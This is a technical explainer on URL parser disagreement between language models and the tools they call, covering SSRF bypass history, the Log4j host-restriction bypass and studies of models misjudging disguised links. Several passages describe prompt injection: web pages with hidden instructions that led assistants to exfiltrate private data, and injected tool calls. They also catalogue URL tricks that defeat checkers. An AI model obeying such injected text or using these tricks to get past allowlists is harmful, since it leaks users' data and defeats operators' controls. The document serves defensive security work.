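# Parser disagreement between language models and the tools they call

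## What a URL is and which programs read it when a model calls a tool

Parser disagreement, also called a "parser differential" by security researchers, is a security flaw in which two programs accept the same input but interpret it differently. A parser is code that turns a string of characters into named parts. Most software contains many parsers, written by different people at different times. Disagreement matters most when one program, the checker, decides whether a request may go ahead and another, the executor, carries it out. For example, the checker might read a web address as pointing to a public documentation site, while the executor reads the same address as pointing to a machine on a company's private network. The executor would then send a request to the private machine, even though the checker had approved only a request to the documentation site.

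Language models are a new source of input for this old problem. To open a web page, an assistant writes a request that contains the address, and a program runs the request. Several pieces of ordinary software, most of them older than the assistant, then parse the address one after another. Strangers can influence what the model writes, including the address.

### The parts of a URL

A URL, or uniform resource locator, is a string that identifies something on a network and gives a way to reach it. Berners-Lee (2005), in *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)*, set out a general grammar for such strings; "URI" is the broader term and also covers identifiers that give no location. An invented address shows every part at once:

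`https://reader@docs.example.com:8443/guides/setup?lang=en#install`

| Part | In the example | Where it begins and ends | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | from the start to the first colon | names the protocol and its rules |
| User information | `reader` | from the double slash to the at-sign | identifies the user to the server |
| Host | `docs.example.com` | after the at-sign, up to the colon or slash | names the machine to contact |
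| Port | `8443` | after the host's colon | picks a service on that machine |
| Path | `/guides/setup` | from the next slash to the question mark | locates the resource, usually in a hierarchy |
| Query | `lang=en` | from the question mark to the number sign | carries further data |
| Fragment | `install` | from the number sign to the end | points to a place within the resource |

The "authority" in a URL consists of the user information, host and port. It starts after a double slash and ends at the next slash, question mark or number sign, or at the end of the string. A program must find both boundaries and correctly split the text between them to know where to send a request. Many addresses leave out the user information and the port. When the port is missing, the scheme can supply a default, such as 80 for `http`.

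The host is the part of a URL that matters most to security checks. It can be a registered name, an IPv6 address in square brackets, or an IPv4 address written as four decimal numbers separated by dots. Berners-Lee acknowledges that this rule is ambiguous, because an IPv4 address also fits the pattern for a name. In that case, the host is treated as an address. The grammar allows IPv4 addresses only in this form, but some platforms also interpret other dotted forms as addresses.

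User information causes a different problem. It comes before the host, where a hurried reader expects the site's name, and someone can choose a user name that looks like a trusted domain. For that reason, Berners-Lee advised programs that display addresses to make this part visually distinct.

Some characters that serve as delimiters in a URL can also appear as data, such as a question mark in a file name. To keep the two uses apart, the writer of the URL replaces the data character with a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits. A program reading the URL has to split it into parts before decoding these sequences, and it must not decode the same string twice. A program that decodes too early treats data characters as delimiters and splits the URL in the wrong places.

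### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a user pastes the address above into an assistant and types "summarize this page". Nothing about the request is hostile.

The model receives one long sequence of text containing the operator's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's message. The URL is ordinary text within that sequence. No separate step extracts the host for the model, so it can identify the site only from the text.

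Some assistants fetch a page before the model has written anything. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that detect an address in the conversation, retrieve the page automatically and place its title, description and text in the model's context. The first parser in such a system is the code that determines where the address starts and ends in the user's sentence. People often type addresses without a scheme, and software guesses the rest. Berners-Lee warned that such guesses are often wrong out of context and that the rules behind them change over time.

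Next the model writes a tool call, which is a request to run a program that gives the tool's name and a value for each argument. According to *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026), each tool usually publishes its name, a plain-language description and a schema that lists its arguments and their types. Most of the types are primitive. For example, a page-fetching tool takes a URL of type "string", so any string satisfies the schema.

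The framework (Ananto and colleagues call it the orchestrator) finds the call in the model's output, separates the name from the arguments and passes them to the matching tool. It identifies only where the address begins and ends. If the call is in JSON, a common text format for structured data, the framework also decodes JSON's escape sequences, and the result is the address that every later program receives. Tool-call parsers can disagree at this step too. If the tool runs as a separate program, the framework may send the call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. The program that offers the tool, called an MCP server, then has to unpack the message again.

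A well-formed tool call doesn't show who wrote it. When Ananto and colleagues had a model merely repeat text formatted like a tool call, the framework ran it. They reproduced this in six frameworks.

The checker may sit in the framework, in the tool or in a proxy on the way to the network. It typically parses the address, compares the scheme, the host and perhaps the port with an allowlist of permitted destinations, such as `docs.example.com`, and refuses everything else. It often ignores the path and the query. One purpose of such a check is to prevent server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an outsider makes a server send a request to a destination that the server's owner did not intend and that the outsider cannot reach directly, often inside a private network.

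The HTTP client, which is the executor here, runs next. In a common design, the checker passes on only its verdict, and the client receives the original string and parses it again. The client needs more of the URL than the checker did. It uses the scheme to choose a protocol, the user information to log in, the host and port to open a connection, and the path and query to build the request. Berners-Lee's rules call for separating the fragment before any retrieval, so the client doesn't send the word `install` to the server.

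The client needs a numeric address to connect. It passes only the host from the URL to a resolver for the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, and the resolver returns one or more addresses. Berners-Lee left each operating system to decide which names it accepts and how it looks them up, so two machines can follow the standard and still resolve the same name to different addresses.

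The server receives the path and the query, along with the host name in a header. It splits and decodes them again to find the right document. It may also respond with a redirect to a new address, and the client then starts over with that address.

The page's text returns to the model, the model writes a summary, and the assistant displays it, perhaps with a link and the name of the site. Displaying these can involve parsing the URL again. Ali and Smith, in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, describe a 2003 flaw in Internet Explorer, where one part of the browser determined which site name to show and another determined which page to fetch. The first part stopped reading the URL at an unusual character and the second continued past it, so users saw the name of a trusted site above a page from a different one.

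In this run, where nothing went wrong, the user saw the address as a single string. The framework, the checker, the client, the server and the display code each handled it, and all but the framework may have parsed it.

### How two correct parsers make an unsafe pair

*Don't mix URL parsers*, a January 2022 post on daniel.haxx.se by Daniel Stenberg of the file-transfer project curl, warns that a program can create a vulnerability if it draws conclusions about a URL from one parser and then gives the same URL to a second parser that interprets it differently. The post advises using only one parser.

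Even careful programmers can't avoid such disagreements just by following the specification, because it leaves parts of the query undefined. Berners-Lee noted that queries often carry pairs of the form "key=value" but laid down no rules for them. If the same key appears twice, one program may use the first value and another the last, and both comply with the specification. If a filter inspects the first value but the application behind it uses the last, the filter inspects a value that has no effect. URLs also have more than one specification, since the web browsers' standards group maintains a rival to the 2005 text.

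Parsers can also disagree about malformed URLs. Berners-Lee recommended that software treat a URL that breaks its scheme's rules as an error, partly because this helps to expose misleading addresses. Many parsers accept such URLs anyway, and two parsers can repair the same one in different ways. Ali and Smith began their survey with a simple model in which two parsers accept the same valid input and build different structures from it, but they found this model too narrow. In a 2022 flaw in Zoom's chat feature, both parsers accepted a badly encoded character that the standard forbids, but they differed over how many characters it stood for. An attacker could use the difference to make one chat message arrive as two.

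The most general account of this comes from language-theoretic security, which Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus, Michael Locasto and Anna Shubina developed in a 2011 Dartmouth technical report, *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*. They treat every input format as a formal language, meaning a precisely defined set of strings, and every parser as a machine that recognizes one. In a system made of several components, each component must handle its own input safely, and all of them must interpret the messages they exchange identically.

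Sassaman and colleagues argue that the second demand fails in practice because separate implementations of one format drift into "mutually intelligible dialects". The dialects agree on everyday traffic, so nobody notices the differences, but they disagree on inputs that only an attacker would bother to construct.

In their notation, a sender encodes a message M as E(M), and the receiver applies a decoding function D. Communication has worked if D(E(M)) = M. An attacker looks for cases where D(E(M)) ≠ M and the receiver does something the sender did not expect. When a checker and an executor both decode the same string s, s is dangerous if D_checker(s) is a permitted request and D_executor(s) is a forbidden one.

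Sassaman and colleagues give an example involving the certificates that confirm a website's identity. An applicant requested a certificate for a name with a null character (a character with the value zero) in the middle. The certificate authority read the whole name, saw that it ended in a domain the applicant controlled, and signed the certificate. Some browsers treated the null character as the end of the name and read only the part before it, which was the address of a well-known payment company. Both ways of determining where a string ends are long established in programming. By their account, the authority read the name correctly, but its signature still certified the wrong site in those browsers.

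They also draw on the theoretical result that no general procedure can decide whether two grammars describe the same language once the grammars are more complex than those of the deterministic context-free languages. That class includes the grammars of several database query languages. They therefore advise keeping input formats simple enough for the comparison to be possible.

The impossibility result probably matters little for URLs. Berners-Lee's grammar contains no rules that refer back to themselves, so it belongs to the regular languages, the simplest class of formal languages, for which equivalence is decidable. But real URL libraries accept strings outside that grammar, and two parsers that accept exactly the same strings can still disagree about where the host ends. For URLs, the more useful parts of the account are the requirement that parsers interpret input identically and the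 warning that ordinary use will not reveal a failure to do so.

The research organization MITRE includes the same idea in its Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of recurring flaws in software and hardware. The list held 956 weaknesses after the release of version 5.0 on October 28, 2026, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). MITRE's *CWE-436*, "Interpretation Conflict", covers the case where one product handles input differently from another and acts wrongly because it misjudges the other's state. A checker that approves a request because it has misjudged what the client will do fits that description closely. MITRE places the entry under a broader one for improper interaction between "correctly-behaving entities", and notes that the weakness generally appears in intermediaries such as proxies, firewalls and anti-virus software. In several of its examples, anti-virus products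 missed a file because of an oddity in a mail header that the recipient's mail program tolerated.

CWE-436 is deliberately abstract, and MITRE asks people classifying a particular flaw to look for a more specific entry beneath it. Version 5.0 lists one, CWE-1471, "Insufficiently Controlled Parser Differential".

### Missing checks and misled models

Two other failures can produce the same symptom, an assistant that contacts a machine it should have left alone.

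A missing check is a different bug from a parser disagreement. If the operator never wrote a rule against internal addresses, a request for one goes through even when the checker and the client read the same host. Momot, Bratus and colleagues make the same distinction in their classification of input-handling bugs, which separates parser differentials from "insufficient recognition", meaning checks too weak for what the program assumes about its input. Missing checks are common in tools built for models. Ananto and colleagues ran automated tests on 3,405 tools from 273 MCP servers and verified bugs in 343 of the tools, about one in ten. They concluded that tools often fail to enforce the limits that their own descriptions promise. For example, a file tool that offers access to one folder may open files outside it.

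Ali and Smith describe a comparable flaw in how Android checked that application packages were genuine. The program that verified a package and the program that unpacked it used different parsers, and one of them could misread a length field as a negative number. The two programs then disagreed about where the contents began, so the system could verify one set of bytes and extract another. The verification rule was sound, and applying a stricter rule to the same misread bytes would not have fixed the flaw.

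The other problem that can look like parser disagreement is prompt injection, in which a model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. Lan and colleagues tested this with the request traced above. The user's message was always "summarize this page", and the page carried hidden instructions to send private data to an outside server. In 480 runs, the assistant sent data out about 89% of the time, and checks of its final answer alone missed 95% of the successful attacks. These rates come from a small model with a minimal system prompt and secrets placed directly in its context, so they are a poor guide to how often a well-defended product would fail. The attack did not rely on parser disagreement, because the outside server had an ordinary address and the assistant contacted the server at that address.

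An investigator can usually tell the cases apart by comparing the host the checker extracted from the exact URL string with the machine the client contacted. If they differ, the parsers disagreed. If they match and the operator's policy should have refused that host, a check is missing. If they match and the policy rightly allows the host, but the user never wanted the request, the investigator should examine the model and its input.

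Prompt injection and parser disagreement can also occur together. In ordinary SSRF, the attacker needs some control over the request, such as a form field that accepts an address. Lan and colleagues point out that with a model in between, the attacker can write plain-language instructions on a web page without knowing the tool's interface. The model turns them into a well-formed call. The attacker's chosen address then reaches the checker, even though the user asked only for a summary.

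Lan and colleagues found that domain allowlists combined with redirect analysis protected much better than defenses in the prompt. But an allowlist reliably blocks an injected address with a forbidden host only if the checker and the client read the address alike. If they read it differently, the checker may find a permitted host where the client finds a forbidden one, and the allowlist fails too. The experiments did not include such a disagreement, so they give no estimate of how often one coincides with an injection. An operator still cannot rely on the model to pass along only safe addresses. Ananto and colleagues recommend treating every argument that satisfies a tool's schema as potentially hostile. For a URL argument, that means suspecting every string that the checker and the client might read differently.

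## How URL parsers are known to disagree

Researchers have published many strings that URL parsers read differently, though nobody has a complete list. Most of these strings belong to a few types. Several of the types exist because the URL has two current definitions and some software still follows older ones.

### Why there is no single URL grammar

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the internet's technical standards as numbered documents called RFCs (Requests for Comments). Its first definition of the URL, RFC 1738, appeared in 1994, and later RFCs revised and extended it until RFC 3986 came out in 2005. Some revisions affected decisions that every parser has to make. Security company Snyk's *URL confusion vulnerabilities in the wild* (2022) gives two examples. RFC 2396 let a semicolon introduce parameters in any segment of the path, but RFC 3986 withdrew the rule. RFC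 3986 was also the first to make the scheme compulsory. A library that has to keep old programs working can't easily adopt such changes, so parsers built on different RFCs remain in use.

In 2012, browser makers began a separate URL Standard through the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG), which maintains the main web standards for browsers. The URL Standard is a "living standard", which its editors revise continually.

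Denicola (2026), reviewing a draft appendix on the differences between the two definitions, points out that the RFCs are grammars. A grammar determines only whether a string matches, and splitting the string into parts is a further step that is hard to do consistently. The WHATWG text instead defines a parser, a procedure that turns a string into a record of named parts. A malformed string therefore has no official reading under RFC 3986, and a programmer who wants to accept it has to invent one. Under the WHATWG rules, many malformed strings have exactly one reading, because the parser often records a "validation error" and continues.

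The argument for the WHATWG approach is compatibility with existing web content. In *Statement regarding the URL Standard*, the standard's editor, van Kesteren (2015), wrote that it should describe the behavior on which all implementations will converge and must not require anything known to break existing pages. Van Kesteren (2018) conceded that parsing differences had led to security problems, but argued that browsers cannot return to RFC 3986 because too much published content depends on their more tolerant parsing. If he is right, the differences will remain unless other parsers change to match browsers.

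In *My URL isn't your URL* (2016), on daniel.haxx.se, curl's lead developer, Stenberg, argues from the perspective of software other than browsers. Stenberg describes servers that send redirects with the wrong number of slashes. Some browsers followed them, but curl and many other libraries did not, and the curl project had to decide whether to accept them. Strict rules also have practical uses. For instance, because RFC 3986 bans spaces, a program looking for URLs in running text can stop at the first space. In the later post against mixing parsers, Stenberg adds that the WHATWG covers only a small number of schemes, shows little interest in aligning with RFC 3986 parsers, and keeps changing its specification. Stenberg also criticizes the IETF for more or less giving up on URLs after 2005.

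A tolerant URL parser takes a lot of code. In *Parsing Millions of URLs per Second*, Nizipli and Lemire (2023) needed about 20,000 lines of C++ to implement the WHATWG standard, roughly half of them for normalizing host names. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, adopted their code, but they found no support for the standard in the Java, Go, PHP and Python libraries they checked that year. A service that checks addresses in Python and fetches them through a browser engine therefore parses the same address under two sets of rules.

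Stenberg and van Kesteren disagree about which rules parsers should follow, but both recommend using one parser throughout a system. Stenberg's reason is that many implementations fall between the two specifications and often follow neither, so programmers can't rely on a library's stated standard to predict how it will parse a given string. In 2018 the curl project made its parser available to other programs, largely in response to research Orange Tsai had presented the year before.

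### When one parser checks and another fetches

Tsai (2017), a researcher at the Taiwanese security firm DEVCORE, presented *A New Era of SSRF* at the Black Hat conference in July 2017. Tsai traced the problem to inconsistency between "URL parsers and URL requesters", that is, between the checker's parser and the executor. Tsai found more than 20 vulnerabilities, which affected built-in libraries of Python, PHP, Perl, Ruby, Java and JavaScript, the download tools Wget and curl, and several products built on them: WordPress, the forum programs vBulletin and MyBB, and GitHub Enterprise.

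The parser disagreements in Tsai's slides concern the authority part of the URL. In one test, Tsai compared curl with eight parsers on a URL containing two at-signs. Five of them, from PHP, Perl, Ruby, Node.js and Go, extracted a different host from the one that curl contacted. The slides also cover line breaks inserted into a request, which are not a parser disagreement but can make a server that uses another protocol execute commands hidden in a URL.

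The curl project quickly patched the flaw, and Tsai got around the patch with a small variation. This time the project declined to act, replying that curl "sort of assumes that you pass it correct input". That is a defensible policy for a download tool, but it leaves the caller to check the input, and the caller's parser may read the URL differently from curl's.

MyBB checked URLs carefully before fetching them, but the check could still be bypassed. MyBB extracted the host with PHP's `parse_url` function, looked up the host's IP address, compared it with a list of forbidden addresses, and then gave the original URL to curl. Tsai found two mismatches between these components. `parse_url` and curl could extract different hosts from the same URL. The lookup function also did not convert international domain names to the form that DNS uses, while curl did. For such a name, the lookup returned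 nothing, MyBB skipped the comparison, and curl converted the name and connected. Another bypass used a DNS answer that changed between the check and the fetch, which is a timing problem and does not require the components to interpret the URL differently. WordPress used the same three components. Tsai reported three ways around its protection in February 2017, and WordPress had not patched them by the time of the talk.

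The most serious case was in GitHub Enterprise, the version of GitHub that companies run on their own servers. Users can give it an address to send notifications to, and a filter blocked the usual ways of writing the server's own address. The filter missed one short numeric form, which the network software accepted. This bug alone let Tsai send only a restricted kind of request, but combined with three other bugs it let an outsider run commands on the server. GitHub paid $12,500 for the report.

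### The Log4j host restriction

Four and a half years later, in early 2022, Snyk and the industrial security company Claroty examined 16 URL parsers and fetching tools and still found the same problems. They sorted the problems into five kinds of confusion: missing or malformed schemes, irregular numbers of slashes, backslashes, percent-encoded text, and "scheme mixup", in which a general parser handles a URL whose scheme has its own rules. Snyk's account of the research lists 15 libraries and four categories, leaving out scheme mixup.

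The two teams reported eight vulnerabilities, though the count is slightly inexact because Claroty includes a curl bug among the eight but lists eight other products. Most are open redirects, which let an attacker use a trusted site to send visitors to an address the attacker chooses. In these cases, the second parser is the visitor's browser. In Clearance, a login library for Ruby, the server's parser dropped two slashes from a stored path, and the browser read the rest as the address of another site.

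Claroty's main example came from outside the study. In December 2021 attackers were exploiting a flaw in Log4j, a Java library that many programs use to write log entries. If a logged message contained a certain kind of text, Log4j treated part of it as an instruction to look something up at a remote address, then loaded the code it found there. Since programs often log text that strangers send them, this let outsiders run code on a great many servers.

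One countermeasure was an allowlist. Before any lookup, Log4j extracted the host from the address and checked it against a list of permitted hosts, which by default contained only the local machine. An attacker could still trigger a lookup, but the lookup could not reach the attacker's servers.

The bypass, recorded as CVE-2021-45046, used an address whose host field held two names separated by a number sign. The check used Java's URI class, which ended the host at the number sign, so it read the host as the local machine and approved the request. The lookup code then parsed the address again. On some systems, mainly macOS, and in some configurations, it read the whole field as one name, which belonged to a domain the attacker controlled, and connected there.

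The flaw was parsing the string a second time with different code. The checker had read the address correctly, since under RFC 3986 a number sign ends the authority. A stricter list would not have helped, because the list already held only one machine. The flaw appeared only on some operating systems, so a developer who tested the same address on an unaffected machine would have seen the restriction hold.

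### How often parsers differ

Tsai and Claroty looked for differences that an attacker could use. Two academic groups measured disagreement more systematically, and both published in 2022.

Ajmani, Koishybayev and Kapravelos, in *yoU aRe a Liar*, tested eight parsers: Chrome's, curl's, PHP's `parse_url`, Python's urllib and urllib3, and the JavaScript libraries uri-js, url-parse and whatwg-url. They extracted 1,445 URLs from the parsers' own test suites, which were full of awkward cases, then ran each suite's URLs through the other parsers and compared the parsed parts. Ignoring cosmetic differences, such as capital letters in a host name, they counted 4,262 inconsistencies. Of these, 56% affected the scheme, host or port, the three parts browsers use to decide whether two pages belong to the same site.

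In these figures, one URL can count several times, once for each parser that differs, and a refusal to parse counts as a difference. Test suites also consist largely of unusual URLs, so the figures don't measure how often parsers disagree about ordinary links. They do show that parsers can disagree even when they follow the same standard, as Chrome's parser and whatwg-url both do with the WHATWG standard. Chrome's parser differed from the expected result on 440 of the 497 URLs in the whatwg-url suite, partly because the test left out a separate step in which Chrome cleans up URLs. Ajmani and colleagues found URLs that Chrome's library misread but the finished browser handled correctly, so a parser borrowed from a larger program may not behave like the program itself.

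Reynolds, Bates and Bailey (2022), in *Equivocal URLs*, compared widely used parsers and found thousands of differences, which they grouped into seven pitfalls for developers. Every parser departed from the standards somewhere. The paper calls a URL "equivocal" if clients with different parsers would send requests to different hosts. Equivocal URLs built for the study evaded both Google Safe Browsing and VirusTotal, two services that judge whether links are dangerous. *WYSISNWIV* (2015), short for "what you scan is not what I visit", had already reported that browsers and link scanners could follow the same address to different pages. Reynolds's dissertation, *URL location ambiguity* (2022), later distinguished nine kinds of difference instead of seven.

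The number of categories ranges from four to nine, more because of differences in grouping than disagreement about the facts. A developer would do better to sort the causes by how each affects the host.

### What each cause does to the host

Some causes of disagreement make parsers extract different parts of a URL as the host, while the rest make them map the same host string to different machines.

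Disagreements over delimiters have produced the clearest failures. The table gives examples from Tsai, Ajmani and colleagues, and Snyk. The examples apply to the versions tested at the time, and some of the failures have since been fixed.

| Oddity in the address | One reading of the host | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Backslash, with an at-sign later on | the name before the backslash (Chrome, urllib3, url-parse, whatwg-url) | the name after the at-sign (urllib, uri-js, PHP, curl) |
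| Two at-signs | the name after the first (curl in 2017) | the name after the last (PHP, Node.js, Go and others) |
| Number sign, with an at-sign later on | the name before the number sign (curl) | the name after the at-sign (PHP before 7.0.13) |
| Too many slashes before the host | the usual host (browsers, and curl up to a point) | no host, only a path (most other libraries) |
| Tab or line break within the host | the name with the character removed (urllib, whatwg-url) | the name with the character kept, encoded or replaced, or an error (the rest) |

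The eight parsers split evenly on how to handle a backslash. Under WHATWG rules, a backslash in a web address counts as a slash and ends the host. RFC 3986 doesn't treat it as a slash, so a parser based on that standard may read on to the at-sign and treat everything before it as user information. Ajmani and colleagues were surprised that the split was so common, because a 2020 report had already led one JavaScript library to fix its handling of backslashes.

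Parsers can agree on a URL's host but disagree on its port. In a part-by-part comparison of the standards on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg notes that when a URL has two port numbers, some parsers use the first, some use the last, and some report an error. A check that permits only the standard web port can therefore approve a request that goes to a database on the same machine. *standardising the url* on ma.ttias.be reproduces a table from that comparison showing known problems of this sort in five of a URL's seven parts.

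The table lists the scheme as one of the two safe parts, which seems fair when the scheme is present and ordinary. When the scheme is missing, the text is a relative reference under RFC 3986, with no host of its own. Chrome and curl assume the text is a web address and find a host, while whatwg-url rejects it. If the text contains a port, some parsers treat everything before the colon as the scheme.

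An empty host matters most when a check uses a list of forbidden hosts, because an empty string is not on the list. Snyk demonstrated this with two Python libraries and an address that had no scheme. One library found no host, so the check let the address through. The other added the missing scheme and fetched a forbidden page. An allowlist would have refused the empty host.

The meaning of a relative URL also depends on the page where it appears. *Guidelines for URL Storage and Comparison* (2026) advises programmers to combine a relative URL with the address of its page before doing anything else with it. The result can still depend on the parser. In WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, links with one slash missing after the scheme used to lead to the site they named. After WebKit brought its parser into line with the standard in 2016, they could instead lead to a page on the site that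 contained them.

Percent-encoding belongs to the second group. RFC 3986 allows encoded characters in a host, and the WHATWG procedure decodes them before it interprets the host of a web address, but many libraries leave them encoded. Snyk found that Python's urllib and requests libraries would contact the local machine when given its address in encoded form, which a simple text pattern for that address would not have matched. Tsai found libraries that decode twice, which makes the disagreement worse because a checker that decodes once misses a delimiter that the client finds. The bug that Claroty and Snyk reported in curl, which Stenberg fixed, also involved encoded bytes in host names.

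Host names in other scripts must be converted because DNS traditionally works with a limited set of Latin letters, digits and hyphens. The conversion rules have changed over time. Tsai compared three versions on a German name containing the letter ß. Two turned the letter into "ss", while the third kept it distinct and produced a different encoded name, so the results were two separate domains that different people can register. The current WHATWG rules also keep the letter distinct, but they accept some names that the strictest version rejects, such as those made of emoji. Names can also differ within a single library. Before a fix, rurl, a URL library for the statistical language R, displayed a host with its original full-width letters even though it stored the ordinary spelling internally.

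An IPv4 address can be written in several forms. Under RFC 3986, any form other than four decimal numbers counts as a name. The WHATWG procedure also accepts octal and hexadecimal numbers and addresses with fewer than four parts, and rewrites them all in the usual form. So a checker that follows the RFC can treat a host as an unfamiliar name when the client treats it as the address of the company's own server. The WHATWG procedure applies these conversions only to a short list of schemes, such as `http`, `https` and `ftp`. For other schemes, it leaves the same characters as plain text.

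Odd spellings of this kind mostly defeat lists of forbidden hosts, because an internal address written in an unusual way doesn't match the entry meant to stop it. An allowlist still blocks the address because it doesn't match a permitted entry. Delimiters are more dangerous to an allowlist, because an attacker can use them to put a permitted name where the checker looks for the host, as in the Log4j bypass.

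### The record since 2023

In March 2023 Leitschuh (2023) opened a public thread in the WHATWG's project to collect security flaws caused by differences in URL parsing. It began with three: an SSRF flaw at the US Department of State, a wrongly chosen authority in Google's Closure Library, and an open redirect involving the Apache web server. In the Apache case, which SonarSource describes, a module checked the redirect by RFC-style rules, and the visitor's browser then parsed it by the WHATWG's rules. Three entries are too few to show how common such flaws are, but they came from different organizations and from software whose developers had already had years of warning. Advisories for vLLM, a program for running language models, have since reported the same class of flaw in AI software.

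People still disagree about who should prevent parser mismatches. In January 2026, a contributor posting as RelunSec complained that the WHATWG standard requires parsers to repair certain malformed addresses. Such repairs suit browsers, but on a server a filter may dismiss an address as invalid while the parser behind it repairs the address and the request goes out. RelunSec (2026) asked for an optional strict mode. Snell (2026) answered that the behavior was long established and well defined, and that applications should do the validation. In a reply about Node.js, Snell also refused to add a strict mode that departed from the standard.

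Van Kesteren (2026) asked why an address that the filter had rejected should reach the parser at all. The question is fair for RelunSec's example, but a filter that fails to recognize a malformed address as forbidden would let it pass. Van Kesteren advised against ever filtering unparsed input and called curl's policy toward bad input a "huge security issue", while acknowledging that attackers did not seem to have exploited it much. For systems that can't rely on one parser, van Kesteren suggested either rejecting any address that produces a validation error or passing on the version that the parser writes out.

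Rejecting URLs on validation errors is difficult in practice. According to the draft appendix that Denicola reviewed in July 2026, parsers seldom report these errors. Denicola added that several of the differences from the RFCs don't produce one, and the conversion of Unicode host names appears to be among them. A program that follows the advice could therefore accept a URL without any warning and pass it to an RFC-based client that parses the host differently.

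The standard has also been internally inconsistent. It contains rules for writing a valid URL and a procedure for parsing one, and the two should agree on which strings are acceptable. In June 2026, after the editors had prepared a correction, an automated comparison on about 1.1 million inputs still found three kinds of mismatch, van Kesteren reported. In one, the writing rules accepted certain hosts ending in a number as domain names, while the parser treated them as IPv4 addresses and rejected them or gave a warning. The editors merged the prepared correction on June 30 and another within two days. Between the two merges, van Kesteren acknowledged that it "can be considered a fact at this point" that the two sets of rules easily become inconsistent.

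## Comparing what the model reads with what the tool acts on

When two URL parsers disagree, a programmer can usually trace the difference to particular lines of code, because each parser follows fixed rules. A language model also reads URLs, but it applies no fixed grammar. It may tell a user that a link leads to a bank when the HTTP client would follow it to someone else's server.

### How a model reads an address

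A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones, before the model receives it. These cuts may not fall where the parts of a URL begin and end. The model predicts what text should come next from these tokens and everything else in its context. A capable model can recite the rule for finding a URL's host and will often apply it correctly, but its design doesn't guarantee that it will do so every time. Its answer also depends on which names look familiar and how the surrounding text describes the link.

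A parser extracts the host from a URL by rule. Control over a host name runs from right to left, so whoever registers `example.com` can create `docs.example.com` or put almost any other words in front. The same person chooses the path and the query. Someone who judges the destination by the most familiar name in the address can therefore get it wrong, because a stranger can put a bank's whole domain name at the front of a host or in the path, and the client will still contact the stranger's server.

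To open the page, the model has to write out the address again, and it can make mistakes. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) lists argument values with no traceable source in the context as one way a tool call can go wrong.

### Disguised addresses and older models

Promptfoo's *LLM Agent Disguised URL Bypass*, an entry in a catalog of AI vulnerabilities, describes web agents that accept a malicious address because it contains reassuring words. Its heading lists seven models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek V3, but its text names all twelve from the study behind the entry, *MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

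Kong and colleagues took malicious websites from public lists, kept their registered domains, and altered only the parts of the address that a site's owner can choose freely: the subdomain (the words in front of the registered domain), the path and the query. Some disguises imitated a well-known site by including its domain name. Others included a phrase describing the link as, for example, a popular service. Each model received a short, ordinary message recommending the link for one of ten purposes, such as tracking a package or checking the weather, and had to judge the risk. Its instructions included a warning to look out for attacks. Each model completed 1,575 trials per purpose, with 15 disguises applied to each of 21 websites and five repetitions of each combination.

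The models accepted between 32.9% and 99.9% of the disguised addresses. Whenever a model accepted 10% or fewer of the addresses for a given purpose, Kong and colleagues had another model analyze the failures and rewrite the disguises, for up to ten rounds. The table shows their results for seven of the models, averaged over the ten purposes.

| Model | Accepted with the first disguises | Accepted after rewriting |
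|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.1% | 32.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 23.1% | 35.7% |
| Qwen-Plus | 30.0% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4o | 34.5% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5% | no rewriting needed |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.5% | no rewriting needed |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 99.9% | no rewriting needed |

Current models would probably do better than the models in this study, because GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and the newest of them from September 2025. The measure counts only malicious addresses, so a model that refused every link would get a perfect score.

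The differences between disguises are more likely to last than the exact rates. The models accepted links more often when the disguise was a phrase describing the site (71.5%) than when it imitated a known domain (60.9%). Kong and colleagues suggest that models have learned the usual form of famous domains and can detect one in an odd place, while a descriptive phrase is normal in a path. The link's supposed purpose also affected the models' answers, though it would not affect a parser's. The models accepted 82.9% of links for weather information, but fewer for package tracking and food delivery, which involve money or personal details.

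Kong and colleagues also compared the internal states of one model, Llama 2 7B, as it processed a phrase inside a URL and the same phrase as an ordinary sentence next to the bare address. The states differed clearly, which the researchers take as evidence that models reason differently about URLs. The result shows that the model's internal states reflect the difference in form, but not that the model works out which part of the URL is the host.

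They attribute the failures to training data that contains too few complete URLs, and too few deceptive ones. To test this, they trained a small model on 280 labeled addresses and used it as a filter. The filter lowered the acceptance rate by 81 percentage points on average across nine purposes it had not been trained for. It still accepted 61% of the disguised links for music recommendations and 70% of those for weather.

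None of this involved parser disagreement. The addresses followed the standard, and a program could have extracted the host from each one and looked it up in the public lists that the sites came from. An allowlist would have blocked the addresses without that lookup.

### What newer experiments measure

Much of the later research is instead about whether a model can tell that a message or website is fraudulent, a task in which the address is only one of several clues.

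In *CLASP* (2025), a study of phishing detection, a model that saw only the URL classified 79.9% of websites correctly. It took 0.68 seconds per address and cost less than two cents per thousand addresses. Those figures are respectable for a first screen, but the model caught only 71.7% of the phishing sites.

In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) measured how much such judgments depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. Eleven models judged 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them with real phishing links, under ten prompts. GPT-4o mini let through less than 1% of the phishing emails when the prompt put security first and 97% when it emphasized efficiency.

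Litvak then told the models to compare the sender's domain with the domain in the link. The best of these prompts caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and wrongly blocked 3.8% of the legitimate ones. But the test favored that rule, because the two domains matched in 98.4% of the legitimate emails. In another set of 73 phishing emails, the attacker had registered one domain and used it for both the sender and the link. The prompts' success rate fell by up to half on these emails. Litvak examined detailed answers in which models had approved such emails, and 98% were consistent with the rule. The models had read the domains correctly and followed their instructions, but a match between the domains doesn't show who owns them.

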